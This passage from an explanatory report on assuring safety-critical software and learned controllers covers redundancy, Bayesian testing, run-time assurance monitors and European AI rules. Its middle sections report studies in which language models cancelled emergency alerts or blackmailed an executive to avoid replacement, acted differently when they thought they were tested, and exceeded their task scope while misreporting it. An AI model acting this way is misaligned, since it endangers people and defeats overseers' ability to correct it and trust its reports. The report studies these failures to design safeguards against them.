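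Shared mistakes explain some of the failures that programs have in common. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases when writing a program. Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that two programs each independently get a hard input wrong 10% of the time and never fail on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates suggests that both programs will fail on one input in a million, but they will actually both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000.

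Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that it did not show that N-version programming was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, and its results support both the finding and the caution. It found 429 joint failures among 48 programs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, a worthwhile improvement, but the average would have fallen below one if the failures had been independent.

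Butler and Finelli show why testing can't establish that a particular set of programs fails independently when failure rates are very low. Suppose each program fails once per 100,000 hours, and two fail together once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

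Comparing two programs, like comparing the two sensors on the redesigned 737 MAX, is more useful when the system has a safe state to enter if they disagree. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, so only an error shared by both would go undetected.

### What prior evidence can add

All these test times assume that engineers know nothing about a system except how it performed in the test. Littlewood and Strigini work out what this implies using Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Someone who begins with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%. To expect a million failure-free hours after that test, they would need to have expected roughly a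 million before it.

Engineers usually have earlier evidence, such as experience with the same methods on other projects or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but find that it adds less than people suppose. For example, if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, someone with no other information should put the chance that the eleventh succeeds at 11/12, or about 92%.

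In a reassessment, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) gave more weight to the chance that a program has no dangerous faults, which they call the probability of perfection. Proofs and careful reviews are evidence that a program has no such faults. A 90% probability of perfection would limit the chance of ever seeing a catastrophic software failure to 10%, however long the fleet flew. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the one-in-a-billion target would face the same risk over 30 years. The 10% is more worrying when it is the chance that the program is imperfect, though, because an imperfect program might fail every week.

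Conservative Bayesian methods combine the probability of perfection with test results. They use the worst case for anything the assessor can't justify, including how often a fault would cause a failure. A fault that caused failures often would have appeared in the test, and one that causes them extremely rarely does little harm. The worst case is therefore a fault whose average time between failures is about the length of the test. The table applies this reasoning to a target failure probability of one in a billion for the next hour.

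| Belief before the test that the program has no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 1 billion | 114 years |
| 50% | 280 million | 32 years |
| 90% | 39 million | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 5 months |

(With no opinion, the answer is one billion hours instead of three because this calculation averages over the possible failure rates, which is less demanding than 95% confidence in a limit.)

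Strong prior evidence can therefore cut centuries of testing to months. But nearly all the gain depends on the figure in the first column, which somebody has to justify. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such records, it is difficult to justify choosing 99% rather than 90%, though the choice changes the test time tenfold.

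The software on NASA's Deep Space One probe, which could plan and carry out its own activities, illustrates both the value and the limits of proof. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that engineers used model checking, an exhaustive search of a program's possible states, on part of this software. They found several timing errors that ordinary testing had missed. During the flight, an error of the same kind in a different part made the controller lock up.

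A formal proof shows only that a program meets its specification. On the 737 MAX, the software moved the tail much as its designers intended, so proving its code correct would not have prevented either crash.

The case for relying on testing and use is strongest for small, simple programs with a precise specification and many copies in service. Littlewood and Strigini contrast a nuclear protection system, which might need only a few lines of code, with an air traffic control network, and reject a single numerical limit for both. A new life-support controller for a single Mars ship would be hard to assess this way, because its software would be complicated and there would be few copies to accumulate hours of use. Freed and colleagues consider long and varied use perhaps the best source of trust in complex software, but spacecraft rarely get such use.

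### When the system acts only in an emergency

An emergency system may sit idle for years, so how often it works when needed is a better measure of its reliability than how long it has run, which is little evidence either way. If it has worked n times out of n, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is the value of s for which sⁿ = 0.05.

| Successes without a failure | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
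|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |
| 2,995 | At least 99.9% |

The first row of the table covers emergency autoland, which has one recorded landing in a real emergency. That landing proves the system can work, but a single success would be unsurprising even if the system failed half the time.

Engineers can stage emergencies instead of waiting for real ones. If all of the roughly 1,600 automatic recoveries in one series of F-16 tests had succeeded, they would have shown a success rate of at least 99.8% in similar conditions. Simulation allows many more tests. In Britain, a protection system for a proposed type of reactor had to fail no more than once per billion demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Simulating three billion demands, at a tenth of a second each, would take 100 computers about five weeks.

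Butler and Finelli recognised in 1993 that testers could run through rare inputs much faster than those inputs arrive in service. Testing a flight control system cannot be sped up in this way, because the system already handles ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood and Strigini argue that, as computers have become faster, the main doubt has shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checks the test results are correct. Staged emergencies also tend to include only the complications that somebody thought of. Autoland's designers, for example, had not planned for the pilots to be awake, as they were in the King Air.

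False activations need a separate test, and ordinary running time counts towards it. A system must run for 300,000 hours without wrongly taking control to show that it does so less than once per 100,000 hours. A fleet of 2,500 light aircraft, each flying 120 hours a year, would log that in one year. A manufacturer could collect this evidence before giving the system any authority, by leaving the pilot in control and recording when the system would have acted.

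### More authority, more scrutiny

The US military's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, holds that engineers cannot judge software by probability of failure alone. It also assigns software to a control category based on how much control the software has and whether anyone can step in. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules, still refers to this edition. A briefing on the standard, *Software System Safety Process in 882E* (2012), explains that the control category and the severity of the possible harm together determine how rigorously developers must examine the software. The table gives the requirements for software that could cause catastrophic harm.

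| Control category | What the software does | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no chance for anyone to intervene before harm occurs | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or gives information on which a person must act at once | The same |
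| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent protection against each hazard | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety information, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in safety | Nothing specific to safety |

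A computer that shuts a spacecraft's hatch at once, without letting the crew veto it, belongs in category 1. If it only tells the crew to leave the module immediately, it belongs in category 2, but developers must examine it just as thoroughly when lives are at stake. The standard thus treats a person with no time to question a machine's advice as little protection. The required scrutiny differs between the two categories only when the possible harm is less severe. If the worst outcome is serious injury, for example, developers no longer have to analyse the code of a category 2 system.

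How much scrutiny the software receives depends on a judgement about whether a person could intervene. A developer who overestimates the crew's ability to intervene puts the software in too low a category and may then skip the work that would have revealed the mistake. Boeing did much the same with MCAS under civil rules. Greater scrutiny makes dangerous faults less likely, but nobody has measured well by how much, so it doesn't establish a failure rate.

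### As safe as the present crew

A regulator could require a machine to be at least as safe as the crew who do the job now, instead of setting an absolute target. This is much easier to test where people often fail. American general aviation has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, so about 300,000 hours without a fatal accident would show with 95% confidence that an automated aircraft did better on the same kind of flying. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable machine could reduce the present risk. The advantage mostly disappears where crews are already very safe. If airline crews had one fatal accident per 10 million hours, the test would take 30 million hours.

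The test is also stricter than the phrase "at least as safe" implies. A machine exactly as safe as the crew would have only a 5% chance of completing it without an accident, and one with half the crew's accident rate would have a 22% chance. A machine only slightly safer than people could save lives, but showing that it does would take a much longer test.

The crew's reliability is also hard to measure. Accident records include the times when people failed, but leave out most of the times when they noticed a fault and dealt with it. Replacing the crew with a machine would lose those unrecorded corrections. The right comparison also depends on who is aboard, as it did for Autoland. No crew has travelled to Mars, so there is no human record to compare with for that voyage.

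An absolute target needs no baseline, and engineers can divide it among the parts of an aircraft, as regulators did to reach the figure of one in a billion. But a machine may miss the target and still be far safer than the people it replaces. For a machine that acts only when the crew have failed, comparison with a baseline is the fairer test of its rescues, because the people aboard would probably die without it. The harm it might do to a crew who were coping needs an absolute limit, like those LeClair and colleagues propose for light aircraft.

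## Learned models as controllers and the simpler systems that limit them

A *learned model* is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. To keep carbon dioxide low in a spacecraft cabin, engineers could write a rule that starts a second filter when the gas passes a set level. Or they could train a neural network, a program containing thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, on recordings of good control. Training changes the numbers until the network's commands come close to the recorded ones. The network might save power by predicting when the crew will exercise, but nobody could trace its decision to start the second filter to a single number.

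### What training changes

Developers of ordinary aviation software start with what the aircraft must do and work down to what each piece of code must do. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that this method may not fully describe a learned model, whose behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. The cabin's designers can still specify the result they want, such as a maximum carbon dioxide level, but they can't write down how the network should respond to every combination of readings.

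This makes the network harder to test. A tester can check the written rule with readings just above and just below its one threshold. The network has no visible threshold, so its response could change anywhere. If it has 20 inputs, each divided into ten ranges, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

A learned model is also more likely to make errors on inputs unlike its training data. If all the recordings come from a crew of four, the network may command too little filtering when eight people share the cabin during a handover, and the command may look normal. A second program could flag the readings as unusual, as learned anomaly detection does, but it would not supply the right command.

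Extra copies of the network do not protect against its errors, because they all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on backups for self-driving systems, notes that learned components are prone to such shared faults and recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

Language models learn from large amounts of text and can produce both text and commands. Their operators instruct them in ordinary sentences. Training makes a model likely to follow those instructions, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

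### Simulated spacecraft and real machines

Most published attempts to control a spacecraft with a language model have been in simulation. *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers* (2025) fine-tuned small, openly available models such as Meta's Llama-2, then applied them to changing orbit, manoeuvring between the Earth and the Moon, and landing. The landing problem had three degrees of freedom, which normally means the simulation tracks the craft's position but not its rotation. *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* (2026) reports that models of this kind produce high-precision thrust commands.

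*Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes a language model agent that came second in a competition to manoeuvre satellites around uncooperative craft in a spaceflight video game. That is impressive for a model that learned mainly from text, but the ranking only compares the agent with the other entries. It does not measure how often the agent fails, and no lives were at risk when a manoeuvre failed in the game.

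*Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* tries to make such a controller justify its decisions. It uses a training method that had worked well in mathematics. The model produces several answers to each problem, and training reinforces the better ones. An explanation could help a crew check a command, provided it reflects how the model arrived at that command.

Learned controllers have also run real equipment, usually with a person or a simpler program ready to take over. In 2023 they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed fighter, and in 2025 one manoeuvred a Swedish Gripen E in test flights. Both aircraft carried pilots who could disconnect the controller. Google first used a learned model to advise its data centre operators on cooling, and in 2018 let it control the cooling directly. A local control system checked each command against safety limits,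 and the operators could switch the model off. Unlike the flights, this was regular service, but the equipment at risk was computers, which can shut down if they overheat.

A language model can also help build a controller without acting as one. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the model proposes, runs and analyses experiments on the ground, and other programs fly the spacecraft. The system repeats each promising experiment with different random starting values, and removes the model's changes one at a time to see which mattered. People have time to find mistakes before launch, but they still need to test the resulting controller, which may itself be a neural network.

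Other systems only give advice. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which organises information for the crew, compares their options and points out uncertainties. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Another product detects nearby aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager expected it might be certified early in 2026.

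A pilot with enough time can catch an error in such advice. But a false report that the sky is clear may do more harm than a false warning, because it gives the pilot no reason to look again.

### The emergency-alert scenario

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models would act against the people they worked for. Its paper *Agentic Misalignment* describes simulations in which 16 models from several developers each handled a fictional company's email. In the most extreme simulation, the model could also cancel automated emergency alerts, a power meant for drills and false alarms. The model's instructions included a warning that cancelling an alert could endanger people.

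The model's goal was to serve American interests, and it learned that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had different goals. The executive then became trapped in a room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. Cancelling the alert would prevent his rescue and therefore the replacement.

Anthropic published results for ten models, each tested 100 times. Five cancelled the alert in between 83% and 94% of runs, two in 65% and 54%, and the other three in 22%, 7% and about 0%. Even a model that never cancelled the alert in 100 runs could have a true rate of up to 3%, at the 95% confidence level, and that figure would apply only to this scenario.

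The researchers excluded models that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when they had no reason to want the executive dead, because those models had apparently misunderstood the scenario. That makes sense in a study of motives, but for someone choosing a system to handle alarms, a model that cancels a real alert out of confusion is as dangerous as one that does so deliberately.

Anthropic's researchers call the scenario extremely contrived and think nobody would or should set up current models this way. They deliberately removed the harmless ways for the model to reach its goal. The prompts also put the important facts close together, which may have suggested to the model that it should use them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

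A related test suggests that artificial scenarios could understate the problem. Researchers asked the model Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, then gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions. The same doubt applies to a spacecraft controller that explains its commands.

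Instructions reduced harmful actions but did not reliably prevent them. When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people, exploit private affairs or leak secrets, Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking documents fell from 96% to 75%.

Later training worked better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, which reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced it to about 3%. They achieved much the same improvement with a smaller and quite different set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have had perfect scores on Anthropic's tests for this kind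 of misbehaviour.

The training experiments tested models for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, so the scores do not show what the newer models would do with an emergency alert. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test could improve the score without reducing misbehaviour on other measures. A manufacturer that trained a controller on its certification tests could likewise make it look safer than it is. Regulators would need to keep some test scenarios secret and include some quite unlike those in the training data.

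### A model that exceeded its scope

The AI company OpenAI found a less dramatic form of disobedience in a model it had intended to sell. Earlier in 2026, its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI then tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

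In September 2026, the month it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the scope of its tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

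OpenAI's testing found the problem before the public could use the model. But a good result for one version did not reliably predict how the next would perform. Spacecraft builders who replaced a learned model with an improved version would have to repeat their tests, as they would after correcting a fault in ordinary software.

The OpenAI and Anthropic results have little bearing on purpose-built controllers, such as a network that converts pressure readings into valve settings. Such a controller receives no emails or instructions in ordinary language, and it cannot cancel an alert unless its designers connect it to the alarm. The 94% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often it would fail.

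The results also do not show that purpose-built controllers are safe. For example, if designers reward a network during training for low carbon dioxide readings, it might learn to blow clean air at the sensor while the air elsewhere in the cabin gets worse. The tests of language models are more relevant to a proposal to put a general-purpose model in charge of a ship's alarms and life support, particularly if operators might later want to switch the model off.

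### Run-time assurance

Since nobody can test a learned controller on every input, engineers can instead limit the damage it does when it is wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and proof all leave a gap, because a machine in the open world will meet conditions that nobody anticipated. *Run-time assurance* addresses this gap with four parts:

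- a complex controller, such as a learned model, which normally runs the system;
- a monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify, which checks whether the system is approaching a safety limit;
- a verified backup controller, which may perform worse but can keep the system within the limit;
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over.

Lui Sha, an American computer scientist, described this pattern in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for engineering and operations, traces the architecture's later spread to aircraft and spacecraft. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update software while the equipment was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight control program had a backup based on older,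 better understood methods from the 747.

Dividing the work this way reduces what engineers have to prove. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail to correct one such error in 100,000. If the monitor and backup fail independently of the controller, an accident happens once per 100 million hours. Testing could never show that the learned controller alone is that safe, because it makes errors far too often. Engineers could instead test the monitor and backup by staging errors.

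The F-16's ground collision avoidance system has the same structure, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. Like that controller, a pilot is capable, hard to predict and impossible to verify. The system made roughly 1,600 automatic recoveries in flight tests and has made rescues since. This record is therefore good evidence that a simple monitor can correct a complex controller in a real aircraft, although it covers only one hazard, collision with the ground.

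### When a train has to switch

The switching rule can be a short calculation. Suppose that a learned controller drives a train at 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), and that the backup is an automatic brake. The brake takes 2 seconds to respond and then slows the train by 1 metre per second every second. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the train needs this distance to stop:

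distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 40 × 2 + 40² ÷ (2 × 1) = 80 + 800 = 880 metres

The monitor must therefore switch to the brake at least 880 metres before an obstacle. It doesn't need to determine why the learned controller hasn't slowed down or whether it was about to.

The calculation assumes that the train keeps a constant speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might accelerate the train until the brake responds. If the train can accelerate at half a metre per second every second, it reaches 41 metres per second and needs about 922 metres to stop. A monitor that checks only once a second must also allow for the roughly 40 metres the train travels between checks.

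The quality of the backup determines how much freedom the learned controller can have. If engineers can prove only half the braking rate, the monitor has to switch 1,680 metres before the obstacle, although the real brakes might stop the train in 880. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this unnecessary margin. They give a mobile robot several backup controllers and calculate during operation where each one is safe to use under current conditions. On a train, the equivalent would be a shorter switching distance on dry rails than on wet ones. Their system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults and protected the robot from a controller trained by imitation.

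### Barrier functions

A monitor can also adjust a command instead of replacing the whole controller. One way to do this uses a *barrier function*, a number that is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the safety limit. For an aircraft near the ground, the function can be:

b = height of the aircraft − (height of the ground + safety margin)

The simplest version of the rule limits how fast b may fall:

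rate of change of b ≥ −k × b

The designer chooses the constant k. If k is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the safety margin may descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above the margin, it may descend at only 10. The permitted rate of descent shrinks with the distance left, so b never reaches zero as long as the aircraft can obey the rule. A filter checks each command against the rule and changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary.

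This simple version would intervene needlessly because it starts to restrict the pilot gently while the aircraft is still high up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) adapts the barrier function for a simulated F-16. The adapted rule depends on the aircraft's speed and attitude, and the recovery begins near the last safe moment. The paper also adds a second set of barrier functions to keep the recovery from stalling or overloading the aircraft.

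The system recovered the aircraft in 499 of 500 randomly chosen simulated dives, which puts the failure rate for similar dives below about 1% at 95% confidence. The paper attributes this success to a method with a mathematical proof of safety. The one failed dive perhaps began in a state that the proof did not cover. A safety rule cannot ensure recovery if it requires a harder pull than the wings can deliver.

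Barrier functions also have two drawbacks that a single switch does not. The filter has to solve a small optimisation problem for each command, and Jäger and colleagues note that it can cause chattering, where commands change rapidly back and forth. In a real machine, this could wear out a valve or shake an aircraft.

### Where the method fails

The train's monitor depends on the speedometer, the brakes and information about what is on the track. Even a correct switching rule can fail if any of these is faulty.

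| What is wrong | Distance at which the monitor switches | Distance the train needs | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 880 m | 880 m | 0 |
| The speedometer reads 36 m/s instead of 40 | 720 m | 880 m | 18 m/s |
| Wet rails reduce the braking rate to 0.8 m/s² | 880 m | 1,080 m | 18 m/s |
| The monitor has no information about the obstacle | Never | 880 m | 40 m/s |

Switching 200 metres earlier would prevent the two slower collisions but not the fastest one. A safety margin can compensate for an error of roughly known size, but not for a frozen sensor or a missing obstacle.

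A wrong sensor reading can also make the monitor take over and endanger a healthy system, as the stall protection did on the Lufthansa A321. A learned controller that used all the available readings might have estimated the aircraft's state more accurately than that simple limiter. The monitor therefore needs sensors at least as reliable as the controller's, and preferably different ones.

Many learned systems make their worst errors in perception, before any controller is involved. If a neural network fails to recognise a person on the track, a monitor that relies on the same network will miss the person too. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore pairs a learned perception system with a simpler safety system and lets the two exchange information.

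A life-support system may have no backup that is safe to switch to. Suppose a learned controller saves power by running the air filters only when necessary, while the backup runs them all continuously. If the learned controller has let the batteries run down, the backup will fail within hours. The monitor has to track the batteries as well as the air, and switch while enough energy remains for the backup to run until the crew can repair the fault.

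The hardest hazards to catch are those the monitor was not designed to check for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing monitors mostly check for immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road, and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its journey with its remaining resources. A spacecraft could likewise make a series of individually safe manoeuvres and end up with too little fuel to return.

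Hazards are especially hard to list for a language model that can take many kinds of action. The train's monitor can calculate a distance, but no similar measure shows how close an email is to being harmful. Designers can still limit particular actions. In Anthropic's scenario, for example, a rule could have prevented the model from cancelling an alert while the room's sensors showed danger. The rule would work whatever the model's reasons, and an engineer could test it in an afternoon. *GURU* proposes a general version, in which a rules engine stands between the learned agents and programs that engineers have already validated, though the engine can block only the actions its rules cover.

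### The rules in Europe

EASA grades AI systems in aviation by their relationship with people. At level 0, they gather and analyse information with no link to a decision, and at level 1 they assist a person. At level 2, they can decide and act automatically while a person oversees them. At level 3, they operate with little or no human intervention.

The rules for the higher levels are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the requirements to specific areas of aviation.

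No rules have been proposed yet for Level 3. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that explores it, including flights on which the responsible person is somewhere else or not present at all. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and was open for comment until 12 August. According to *GURU*, two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are still writing a joint process for developing learned components, and the American nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

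The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a broader requirement for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice their own tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse the output. People must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

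These duties do not apply yet. Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026) reports that European negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them, and the change became law that July. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts.

The Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 requires the EU to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as the response. The Act treats trains similarly. A stop button suits a train, but an aircraft in flight or a cabin full of people has no safe state to stop in, so rule-makers will have to decide what must take over when the button is pressed. EASA already warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects developers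 to show that the person's role is realistic in an emergency. Where it isn't, the button would have to start a backup controller that can keep people alive without their help.
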